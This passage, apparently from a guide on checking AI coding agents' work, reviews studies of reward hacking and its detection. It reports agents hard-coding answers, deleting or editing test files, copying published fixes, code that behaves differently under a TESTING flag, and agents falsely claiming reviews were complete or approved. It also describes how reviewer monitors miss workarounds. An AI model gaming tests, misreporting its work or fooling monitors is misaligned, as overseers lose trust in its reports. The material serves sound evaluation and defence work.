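The finished translation matched the old version, but Kling doesn't report how many mistakes the comparison exposed along the way, so we can't tell how often the agents went wrong. To match the old version, the Rust code imitates details of the C++ code that a programmer starting afresh would do differently. Kling plans to simplify it once the old version is gone. Any bug in the old version that affects the bytecode is now in the new one too. Kling accepted this, ranking compatibility with the old version first and correctness "a close second".

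Willison (2026) thinks such work is much safer when you can compare results with those of a trusted program. But Ladybird had a working reference, more than 65,000 tests and a founder who knew the code. An owner who asks an agent for a new product usually has none of these.

### Independent programs and recorded output

When there is no older version, a different program that does the same job can be the reference, as GCC was for the C compiler that Claude agents wrote. The reference can also be a short, slow program that covers only one part of the work. Naziri and colleagues had an agent test cronie, which runs jobs on a computer at set times. From the manual, the agent wrote a 92-line program that works out when a job should run, and compared its answers with cronie's on generated schedules. In the day-of-week field, `*/2` means every second day from Sunday (Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and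 Saturday), but cronie's tool for listing upcoming jobs also listed a run at midnight on Monday.

A third kind of reference is **recorded output**, which a tester saves from one run of a program and compares with later results. Programmers also call this snapshot or golden testing. The clinic could save the fees its old system charged for last year's cancellations and compare them with the fees the new program charges for the same cancellations. These are real cases, including odd ones that nobody would think to invent, and the test doesn't need the old system once the fees are saved.

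Recorded outputs serve as the expected answers, so they need the same protection as hidden tests. An agent that can change them can make a failing test pass by recording the new output as correct. The comparison also has to ignore details that change on every run, such as the time or a booking number, or it will fail even when nothing is wrong.

### Whether AI-written properties find real bugs

Several groups have studied whether AI agents can write good rules. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) instructed Claude Code to read a piece of software and its documentation, propose rules that the text supports, write Hypothesis tests and investigate every failure before reporting it. The agent produced 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 reports drawn from the 80 percent that a model had rated highest. They judged 56 percent of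 those 50 to be real bugs and 32 percent to be worth reporting to the developers.

One bug was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. A function that should never return negative random numbers sometimes did, and NumPy's developers accepted a fix. The average cost was $5.56 per report, or about $10 per real bug.

Naziri and colleagues used almost the same instructions with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including compilers and databases. They sent the developers 180 reports. The developers confirmed 109, rejected 3, and had not yet settled the other 68. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Of the 180 reports, 24 concerned crashes, hangs or similar errors. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only by checking them against a rule or comparing them with something else.

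The developers rejected few reports because the researchers had filtered them. A model discarded false alarms, and a person then read each remaining case before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered failures, only 9 were real bugs. A team that uses this method has to filter failures the same way, or an agent may change code that was already correct.

In these two studies, only the bugs that agents found could be counted. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, so they could also count the bugs that agents missed. The agents were given the documentation and told to write property-based tests. The weakest of nine models found 42 percent of the bugs and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83 percent. In a sample of the failures, the two most common causes were generating inputs from too narrow a range and filtering out the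 inputs that would have exposed the bug.

Instructions made a large difference for some models. When asked only to write a test that fails, Claude Opus 4.8 found 39 percent of the bugs, because it usually stopped after the first one. Instructions to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation raised this to about 81 percent. Combining tests written under different instructions also helped. Sonnet 4.6's property-based tests reliably found 87 percent of the bugs, and adding the tests it wrote without those instructions raised the figure to 95 percent.

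Jing and colleagues had chosen bugs that a property could expose, and results can be much worse when bugs aren't selected that way. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined AI-written tests of AI-written programs. The tests detected at most about 30 percent of the faults, even after corrections and with a description of the right behaviour and inputs known to trigger those faults.

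### Luu's experiments

The programmer Dan Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a company that designed processors and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 computers generated and ran tests day and night for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Luu (2026) recalls in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu now has AI models write programs that generate random tests. These programs find real bugs within minutes on most projects, but the models choose inputs poorly unless a person directs them.

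In September 2026, Luu tested whether naming a testing technique in the request helps. The task was to write a program in Rust for Zstandard, a file-compression format, from its public specification. Luu tried 30 sets of instructions, including one with no advice about testing. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the task 160 times with each set, half at medium effort and half at higher effort. Luu ranked the sets by how often the finished program passed every hidden test.

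| Instruction | Rank out of 30 | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Use property-based testing | 2 | Wrote mostly simple tests, which sometimes found bugs |
| No advice about testing | 9 | Wrote ordinary tests |
| Use metamorphic testing | 11 | Checked sensible relations, but not in the parts where bugs were common |
| Use fuzzing (random inputs) | 15 | Mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected at once |
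| Use QuickCheck, a property-based testing tool | 25 | Checked only one property in 63 of 160 runs |
| Use differential testing (reference comparison) | 28 | Never built two complete programs to compare |

No technique stood out, and Luu warns against taking the order too seriously. "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, ranked 6th. Two instructions that both led to property-based testing ranked 2nd and 25th, so the ranking is weak evidence about the technique itself.

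According to records of their work, the agents usually wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a few superficial ones in the requested style. A technique could work well when they used it properly. Only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs generated random inputs with the structure of real compressed data, but about half of those 10 found real bugs.

Even a test that checked the right behavior could miss a bug if its input was badly chosen. Zstandard requires programs to read some data in reverse order, and agents often got this wrong. Some of their tests used data that was the same forwards and backwards, so a program that read it in the wrong direction passed.

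Luu wrote the top-ranked instructions, a short list, in a couple of minutes. The agent is supposed to name the likely mistakes in advance and choose inputs for which each mistake gives a different result. The agents followed the instructions only in part, and the experiment covers one task and one model, so the first place may be luck. But the advice is sound, and anyone who asks for property-based tests can check whether the agent followed it by asking for the rules in ordinary language and 20 of the generated inputs. From those inputs, the clinic's manager could see that all 20 appointments cost more than 40 dollars.

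### Where rules and comparisons fail

Sorting is unusually easy to define completely. Run-length encoding, which shortens "aaab" to "3 a's, 1 b", is only slightly more complicated. Yet F# for Fun and Profit lists four sensible rules for it that a program can satisfy even if it wrongly adds characters to both ends of the right answer. A fifth rule, that decoding the result must give back the original text, would catch this error. That rule is also weak on its own, because an encoder and a decoder that both do nothing satisfy it.

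A rule can also be wrong. The agent in Maaz and colleagues' study tested the rule that a function for the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and reported a bug when it didn't. The developers replied that the function worked as intended, because some of its dates belong to a different calendar. The researchers acknowledge that their agent cannot distinguish a bug from a deliberate decision. If such a rule were in a test suite, a coding agent would have to break a correct program to pass.

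Generated inputs may be unlike real ones. Random text rarely contains commas, so it barely tests a function that splits text at commas. Random bookings rarely include two patients trying to book the last appointment at the same moment, although this may happen every Monday morning. Last year's real bookings can fill some of these gaps, but not for a feature nobody has used yet.

Reference programs can have bugs too. Naziri and colleagues report confirmed bugs in GCC, the compiler Clang and the database PostgreSQL, all mature programs that people use as references. When two programs disagree, somebody has to check the requirement to decide which one is wrong, or whether the requirement allows both results. An agent that only has to match the reference will copy its bugs.

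Agreement is weak evidence if both programs come from the same model. In Luu's experiment, agents that compared two pieces of their own code had often written the same code twice, including the bug. For the clinic, two agents might both treat "24 hours before" as "the same time the day before". Their programs would then agree on every input, even when the clocks change overnight and both are wrong. A program with a different origin is a better reference, and so are a few answers that a person worked out by hand.

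Some rules are clear but hard to check because the program doesn't output the information the tester needs. cronie's manual explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it has read a particular line. The agent in Naziri and colleagues' study used cronie's limit of 1,000 settings to find out. It wrote 1,000 settings and then added the line in question. If cronie gave an error, it had read the line as a setting. Few testers would think of this, and it is usually easier to have the program report the information.

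A new product may have no older version, competitor or records to compare with. Its calculations must still obey rules, for example that two patients never hold the same appointment and that the charges add up to the money received. Property-based tests, which check such rules, are a poor way to find faults in how a screen looks, so Jing and colleagues excluded those faults from their collection. Rules about appointments and charges also can't show whether patients understand the cancellation terms.

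## Reviewers that read the code and the work record

A program can behave correctly whenever somebody tests it and wrongly the rest of the time. The clinic's late fee should be 40 dollars or the price of the appointment, whichever is lower:

```python
def late_fee(price):
    if os.environ.get("TESTING"):
        return min(price, 40)
    return 40
```

The second line looks up a setting that the clinic's testing software switches on. While the setting is on, the function calculates every fee correctly, so it passes visible tests, hidden tests and any number of generated ones. In ordinary use, a patient with a 30-dollar appointment pays 40 dollars. Anyone who can read code will notice that lookup within seconds. The reviewer can be a person or a model, and both do better when given the right material and a precise question.

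### What to give the reviewer

| Material | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The request | Requirements that the code ignores |
| The finished code | Special cases, or a component that nothing uses |
| The tests | Whether an odd special case matches a value in a test |
| The record of the work (commands, output and edits) | Copied answers, weakened tests, or checks that never ran |
| Results from a testing system the agent cannot change | Whether a shortcut actually produced the pass |

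The work record alone is a poor basis for judging whether an agent cheated. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model received the task, the record and the reported outcome for 40 runs, but no independent evidence of how the testing system had reached that outcome. It missed 65 percent of the runs in which the agent had cheated and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the honest ones, which is worse than guessing. The record shows what an agent tried, but someone also has to check whether the attempt could affect the tests and whether it changed the result.

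The table leaves out the agent's final message. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such messages with what agents had actually done. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report what the review had covered. Each set was small enough for every model to take in at once. The researchers then used the records to work out which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even a single line unique to it.

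In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 percent. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and the agent missed 58 percent of them in reviews it falsely claimed were complete, compared with 32 percent in reviews where it had opened every file.

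These rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than weaker ones from the same company. Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents increased the number of files read, but at least 83 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading.

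The agents in this experiment were doing a reviewer's job, so a reviewer model may also report "no problems found" for files it never opened. A script can check this by comparing the list of files with the record of the review. The verdict should also go directly to the person who asked for the review, because Transluce found real sessions in which coding agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

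### How to word the question

"Is this code correct?" invites a yes or no with nothing to check. For the clinic, the instructions could be:

```text
You have a request, the finished code, the tests and the work record.
For each requirement, answer "met", "not met" or "cannot tell".
Quote the code or command output that supports each answer.
If you have nothing to quote, answer "cannot tell".
List any code that behaves differently during a test.
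Do not treat comments or the agent's final message as evidence.
List the files you did not read.
```

A useful answer from the reviewer would be that the fee requirement is not met, with the line `return 40` quoted. The manager can then ask for a test that runs with the `TESTING` setting off and checks whether a 30-dollar appointment costs 40 dollars.

Detailed instructions can make a reviewer much more accurate. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra agents' reports on their own work, along with the work records, and tested two sets of instructions for finding false or unsupported claims. One asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The other described common kinds of false claim and told the model to compare each claim with the record and cite evidence. With the detailed instructions, the share of false claims it found rose from 60 to 87 percent, and the share of its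 accusations that were right rose from 79 to 91 percent. Because the instructions differed in several ways, we can't tell how much of the gain came from asking for evidence.

Strict demands for evidence can cause false alarms too. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does. The detailed procedure flagged the claim because the agent had never checked whether the file existed.

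The question should also make it easy to clear an honest agent. In *FrogNano*, simple rules first pick out suspicious records. The reviewer model's instructions then say that most of these are false alarms and that its job is to discard them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instead has the reviewer give a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Because models use different parts of the scale, each reviewer model has its own threshold for raising an alarm, set with the aim of flagging 5 percent of honest answers.

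### EvilGenie: three ways to detect a workaround

Gabor and colleagues compared reviewer models with two other methods in EvilGenie, their November 2025 collection of 154 programming puzzles. Each agent had ten minutes per puzzle, with most of the tests open to it. The researchers looked for workarounds in three ways:

- **Hidden tests:** they held back 30 percent of each puzzle's tests, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.
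- **File checks:** they flagged any change to the test files or their deletion.
- **Reviewer models:** a model read the puzzle and the finished program, without the tests or the work record, and classified the program as a workaround, a rule of thumb or a legitimate attempt. It had to quote the code that supported its verdict.

A person then examined the flagged programs. The table shows the final verdicts on the 145 puzzles with fair tests.

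| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Rule of thumb | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Hidden tests added little. Across all 154 puzzles and the three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were clear workarounds, three were rules of thumb, and four were honest attempts. Of the honest attempts, three were too slow for a large hidden case and one missed an unusual input. Each of these four failed just one hidden test.

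On the fair puzzles, six of Claude Code's rules of thumb passed the visible tests, and three of those six also passed the hidden tests because no test covered a case where the rule went wrong. The hidden tests did reject every hard-coded program that had passed a fair puzzle's visible tests. Gabor and colleagues therefore suggest using hidden tests as a first filter before a reviewer model, which costs more to run.

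The file checks caught real tampering, but they didn't catch any wrong programs. In five runs, Gemini CLI deleted the test files after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. In another run, it removed the time limit from the testing script, although its program was correct and would have passed anyway.

Reviewer models did best. On the fair puzzles, GPT-5 caught every known workaround by Codex and Claude Code and raised one false alarm. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. But the two agents' 308 programs across all the puzzles included only 12 known workarounds. People examined 27 programs closely and spot-checked some of the rest, so a workaround that every method missed could have gone unnoticed.

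The other nine puzzles had faulty tests. In one, the task was to find any pair of numbers that met a condition. For one input, the first number could be any positive number, but the test accepted only 20250126. An agent could hardly pass without copying that number from the test file. All three agents hard-coded answers far more often on these puzzles than on the fair ones. Gemini CLI did so on two of the nine.

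Reviewers also found these puzzles harder. One puzzle required positive whole numbers, but one of its tests had 0 in the expected answer. Codex added a special case to pass that test. GPT-5 reviewed the program without the tests, so it couldn't tell that the special case matched one of them and took it for an ordinary mistake. This is a good reason to give reviewers the tests.

All three agents ran 2025 models. Ghosh's results for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 suggest that newer models do better on some simple puzzles. However, models still take shortcuts at high rates in tasks where the shortcut is easier. In the machine-learning tasks that Prasad and colleagues published in August 2026, each with a planted shortcut, the average rate of taking it ranged from 21 percent for a Kimi model to 76 percent for a Claude Opus model. Reviewers are also improving. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026)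 reports that a more capable reviewer model is better at telling a workaround from an honest failure.

### Why reviewers do worse on long records

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, January 2026) reports a much less favourable result. Its dataset, TRACE, has 517 records of conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them honest. The best reviewer, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged one record at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several.

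Each score is the average of two marks, one for identifying workarounds and one for identifying honest records, so it is not the share of workarounds caught. Misses and false alarms lower both marks. On an even mix of workarounds and honest records, random guessing would score about 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest record, but it scored badly because it missed most of the workarounds.

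The difference from EvilGenie probably has several causes. EvilGenie's reviewers read one short program that should solve one precisely stated puzzle. TRACE's records average 26 messages and cover 54 kinds of misconduct, from rewritten tests to code padded with comments to make it look better. Coding agents also wrote TRACE's records specifically for the test and were told to make the misconduct subtle and let it emerge gradually, whereas EvilGenie's agents weren't told to hide anything. TRACE therefore comes closer to testing how well reviewers detect deliberately hidden misconduct, and its score doesn't predict how many ordinary workarounds a reviewer would miss.

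The reviewers' mistakes are more useful to know about than their score. They were fairly good at identifying mechanical tricks, such as changing a test, but poor at recognizing misconduct that depended on what the user wanted. They often cleared an agent because the user had accepted the work without noticing the problem. They also cleared agents that were open about a shortcut, and dismissed fake solutions as poor engineering. When they were right, they had usually quoted the specific code and worked out what it would do. For example, one noted that a test would always pass because it compared two identical values.

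Comparing records helped every model, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 points when it was given ten records at a time. If the clinic has several attempts at the same page, it makes sense to show them to the reviewer together, because an attempt with a special case for one price stands out next to four without it.

### What only the record shows

Sometimes the finished code is good but its source is a problem. Cursor investigated this for SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real projects that have already published the repairs. Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells a coding agent and prefers its own private benchmark to public ones like this.

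In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a reviewer model examined 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. The reviewer saw the task and the record, but not whether the solution had passed. It concluded that in 63 percent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known repair instead of working it out, usually from the web and less often from the project's stored history. The article does not compare the reviewer's verdicts with human ones.

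Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the tasks again. Claude's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. Cursor's account is more credible because it reports a larger fall for its own model. The rerun also suggests that Claude could probably have written most of the copied repairs itself. If it had been unable to solve any of the tasks in the 63 percent where it looked up the repair, its score would have dropped by about 55 points instead of 14.

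If an agent reuses a published solution on a benchmark, the measurement is ruined, but a clinic that wants a working booking page may be happy with the reuse as long as the licence allows it. The reviewer therefore needs to know which methods are acceptable, and people rarely include this in the request.

Reviewing records can also improve an agent's training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team combined better-checked tasks with monitoring of the agent's behaviour. Across three sets of SWE-bench tasks, the share solved with a shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, and the share solved without one rose from 40 to 61 percent.

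### What human reviewers reject

Human reviewers apply standards that tests and searches for workarounds don't cover. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared automatic scoring with human review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It gave 18 tasks from two large public projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the project developers' tests, which it could not see, on 38 percent of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's proposed changes and judged that none was ready to use.

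Four of those 15 had passed the tests. Only one failed to do what the task required, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours a typical task had taken the original developer. These are rough figures from METR's staff, not from the projects' developers.

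METR addressed that weakness in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). Four developers who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68 percent of the human changes. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR still found that the developers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The newest model was from September 2025, and none of the models had a chance to respond to comments, which a human developer would have had.

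The reasons for rejection ranged from untidy code to not solving the problem at all. A clinic should ask its reviewers to record these separately, because a page that charges the wrong fee has to go back to the agent at once, while code that works but is hard to maintain can wait.

### Reviewers that operate the program

A reviewer can run the program to check whether a suspected fault is real. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work, using seven coding models. In the most successful designs, a separate, cheaper model starts in a fresh session with the request and a working copy of the program. It can run its own checks but has instructions not to change the work. It sends its findings to the coding agent, which makes the repairs.

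The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven models. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Who checks the work | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, following instructions given at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| The agent, after reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
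| The agent, when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate reviewer | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The separate reviewer raised the total cost by at most 25 percent. Making the agent recheck its own work before finishing raised the cost by 48 to 76 percent. A second round of review raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 62.7 to 65.6 percent, but going to four rounds added only another half a percentage point.

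One task was to translate a COBOL program into Python. The agent's own checks all passed. The reviewer then tried a subtraction that gave a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the COBOL version had no room for one. The agent reproduced the error and fixed it, and the program passed the final tests. In a run without a reviewer, the same model declared success but failed those tests.

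Zhang and colleagues also had people compare finished products for 18 visual tasks, such as games and interactive charts. Participants preferred the version made with a separate reviewer 13 to 24 percentage points more often than the one made without. The Qwen Team likewise uses a reviewer that clicks through web pages in a browser, partly because models can get higher marks just by writing longer code when the reviewer only reads the source.

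In these experiments, reviewers that had only the request and the changes did better on the visual tasks than those that also had the work record. On the coding tasks, the results were mixed. The record is necessary to find out how the agent got its answer, but a reviewer looking for faults in the program may do just as well without it.

The experiments measured how much the finished work improved, not whether reviewers detected workarounds. An operating reviewer would catch the clinic's faulty fee function only if it ran the website with the `TESTING` setting off, as it is for patients, and tried an appointment that costs less than 40 dollars.

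### False alarms, shared mistakes and long code

Even a good reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if workarounds are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a workaround, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the honest changes:

```text
workarounds flagged:      0.80 * 20  = 16
honest changes flagged:   0.05 * 980 = 49
share of flags that are right: 16 / (16 + 49) = 25%
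```

The reviewer misses four workarounds, and three out of four flags are wrong, so somebody has to check each flag before sending the work back. The most reliable way is to turn the flag into a test. If the reviewer reports that a 30-dollar appointment costs 40 dollars, a test can book one and check the price.

Adding a second model as a reviewer helps less than one might expect. Three of the best reviewers in TRACE gave the same verdict on 91 percent of the records, about as often as a single model agreed with itself when it judged them again. Since all three made many mistakes, they must have shared a lot of them. A reviewer can also share a mistake with the agent that wrote the code, such as misreading "24 hours before" on the night when the clocks change. The reviewer should therefore receive the manager's written answers to questions about what such wording means.

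The code itself can mislead a reviewer model. For example, an agent could write the comment "the manager approved this exception" above a special case, and a model that takes the comment as true will accept the special case. Hidden tests are less vulnerable to this because they check only what the program does.

Length is harder to deal with. Smyth and colleagues used files short enough for every model to take in at once, yet the models read every line in only 19 percent of the runs. Contest puzzles like EvilGenie's are also easier to review than larger projects. Gabor and colleagues point out that reviewer models did substantially worse on the SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench than on its puzzles.

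One remedy is to divide a long program among several reviewers and have a script confirm that each has opened its share. But some faults are visible only when one reviewer reads two parts together. The booking site stored its bookings in one list and looked for free rooms in another. Each function looked correct on its own, so two reviewers with one function each would have approved both.

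## What changes when the generated system is large

Tests that try one feature at a time, like reviewers who each read one part of the code, can miss faults that appear only when features are combined. The problem gets worse as a program grows, because the number of combinations rises much faster than the number of features.

Suppose the clinic's booking system now has 50 features, such as moving an appointment, paying by card and sending a reminder. Fifty tests can try each feature alone. Trying every group of two or three takes many more:

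```text
pairs:   (50 * 49) / 2      =  1,225
triples: (50 * 49 * 48) / 6 = 19,600
```

At one second per test, testing the pairs takes about 20 minutes and testing the triples takes almost five and a half hours. A test that clicks through the pages in a browser could easily take 20 seconds, and at that speed the triples would take four and a half days. Adding one feature creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new triples. Zhao and colleagues gave this growth as a likely reason for SpecBench's larger gaps on longer programs.

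### Covering every pair with a few tests

One test can use many features at once, so the clinic doesn't need a separate test for each pair. **Combinatorial testing** means choosing a small set of tests in which every pair appears at least once. Take three choices with two options each:

| Test | Booked through | Appointment moved | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website | No | In advance |
| 2 | Website | Yes | At the clinic |
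| 3 | Reception | No | At the clinic |
| 4 | Reception | Yes | In advance |

There are eight possible combinations, but these four tests cover all the pairs. Any two columns contain all four combinations of their options.

The saving grows quickly with the number of features. If each of the 50 features can be on or off, nine tests cover every pair in all four states (both on, both off, and either one on without the other). In the first test, every feature is off. Each feature is then on in five of the other eight tests, and no two features have the same five:

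```python
from itertools import combinations

tests = [set() for _ in range(9)]
for feature, five in zip(FEATURES, combinations(range(1, 9), 5)):
    for number in five:
        tests[number].add(feature)
```

`combinations` lists the 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight, which is enough to give each of 50 features a different set of tests to be on in. Any two features must be on together in at least two tests, since each is on in five of the eight. Because their sets differ, each is also on in some test where the other is off.

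Covering every triple takes more tests, but far fewer than 19,600. If 100 tests each switch every feature on or off at random, there is at least a 75 percent chance that together they cover all eight on/off combinations of every triple.

Covering a pair of features doesn't guarantee that the tests will find a fault in it. Each of the eight larger tests has about 31 features on, so someone has to work out the correct result for that combination, and a failure doesn't show which features caused it. Some features can't be on together, so a real set of tests has to avoid those combinations. The method also doesn't account for the order of actions, although moving an appointment before cancelling it is different from trying to move it afterwards. Nor does it account for specific values, so it would not find a fee that is wrong only for a 39-dollar appointment.

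The four tests in the table can also miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. For example, the system might lose the payment when a patient who booked and paid on the website moves the appointment. None of the four tests includes that combination, though it may be one of the most common at the clinic.

### How 16 agents built a C compiler

A C compiler is a well-documented example of a large program written by agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. By February 2026, the agents had produced about 100,000 lines of code.

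Each agent worked in its own copy of the project. It claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, so that no other agent would take the same one. When it finished, it merged its changes with the other agents', and a new session began. No agent was in charge, and most chose the next obvious problem.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of the effort into the tests, because with an imperfect check "Claude will solve the wrong problem". The testing software printed only a few lines, since a model can consider only a limited amount of text. A quick option ran a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent had a different sample, which stayed the same between runs so that the agent could tell when it had broken something. If the samples are independent, 16 samples of 10 percent cover only about 81 percent of the tests, so someone still has to run the full suite regularly.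 Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

Once the test suites were at a 99 percent pass rate, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. This division of labour failed with the Linux kernel, which is effectively one huge test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference:

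1. Compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. Run the kernel. If it works, the fault isn't in the files from Claude's compiler.
3. If it fails, compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again.

If one file out of 1,000 caused the failure, halving the set of possible files each round would find it in about ten rounds. Because the selections were random, the agents could look for different bugs at the same time. But even after Claude's compiler could handle every file, some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked separately, and finding those pairs took a further search.

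The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. On ordinary PC processors, however, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC to compile this stage instead. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats here". A test that checks only whether Linux starts would pass whether or not the compiler used GCC. Removing GCC from the test computer, a form of ablation, would expose the dependency.

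### What others found in the compiler

Zhao and colleagues later ran the compiler on SpecBench's C compiler task. It passed 97.8 percent of the 46 tests that SpecBench shows to agents, and 83.3 percent of the 299 that it normally hides. The 299 tests consist of three groups:

| Group | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Programs that combine several features | 88 |
| Programs from GCC's "torture" test suite | 150 |
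| Invalid programs that a compiler must reject | 61 |

Nearly all the failures were in the last group. For example, the compiler accepted a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two, and another that stores the word "hello" as a number. The published pass rates imply that it accepted at least 43 of the 61 invalid programs. A programmer who used it would get no warning of many ordinary mistakes.

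The overall score of 83.3 percent can mislead because it includes 150 tests from the torture suite, which the agents had used during development. If the compiler passed all 150, as Zhao and colleagues' account implies, it passed only about 66 percent of the other 149, and that figure depends on how many invalid programs the researchers included. Reporting the groups separately makes more sense, since the compiler did well on one kind of requirement and badly on another.

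An experienced compiler writer independently found the same weakness. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that the compiler handled many rare features of C but missed errors such as two variables with the same name in the same scope. Zhao and colleagues blame the torture suite, which checks only valid programs. The compiler writer instead suggests the cause is that the model learned from published code, nearly all of which is valid. Both may be right, but the test suite is easier to fix. There is already a free collection of tests for the 80 relevant rules in the C standard.

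Claude's compiler also mistranslated some valid programs. Regehr (2026) discusses results from Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs. The compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Mistranslating a program is more dangerous than rejecting it, because the user gets a program that runs and gives wrong results. These failures also show that a 99 percent pass rate on established test suites doesn't mean that 99 percent of new programs will work.

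Lattner (2026), who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviews the design in *The Claude C Compiler*. He calls the project real progress and compares the result to a good textbook compiler. But several choices looked as if the agents had aimed at the tests instead of a general solution. C programs rely on header files, which describe the functions a computer's system offers. The compiler apparently could not read the system's own headers and instead had the parts its tests needed built in. Lattner expects it to do poorly outside its test suite, which fits the results from random programs.

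Shape of Code found another part of the compiler that didn't do its job. The compiler has code to avoid repeating the same calculation, a standard way to make programs faster, but the machine code it produced for a few small tests still repeated calculations. Ordinary tests miss this because the program's results are correct either way. A better test compiles a program with a repeated calculation and counts how often the calculation appears in the machine code.

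Accounts of the compiler's size differ. Carlini gives 100,000 lines and Zhao and colleagues give 186,000. Shape of Code gives a total of 106,000, but also reports 351 files averaging 531 lines each, which comes to about 186,000. The 106,000 figure may be a misprint or may leave out comments and blank lines. The agents also continued to change the compiler after Carlini's article.

They also disagree about supervision. Zhao and colleagues describe "continuous human supervision", while Carlini says the agents worked without active human intervention. According to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a person guided the work only by writing test cases. Carlini ran the project and is the best source on this. But Carlini also watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests in response, which is a kind of supervision. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a person reading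 the code as it developed would have noticed the problem with invalid programs. It shows, however, that an expert who spent most of the project on tests could still leave out an important kind of requirement.

### When the requirements keep changing

Large systems change while people use them, so a feature that worked last month may no longer work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 61 tasks in existing projects. Each task adds requirements in up to eight stages. In one, the user asks for a menu that creates connected shapes in the drawing program Excalidraw, and later asks for the connecting lines to follow a shape when somebody drags it. After each change, automatic tests check the new behaviour, everything the user asked for earlier, and what the program could do before the task.

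The table shows the share of tasks in which everything worked at the end.

| How the agent learned the requirements | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of what failed | 64.1% | 72.1% |

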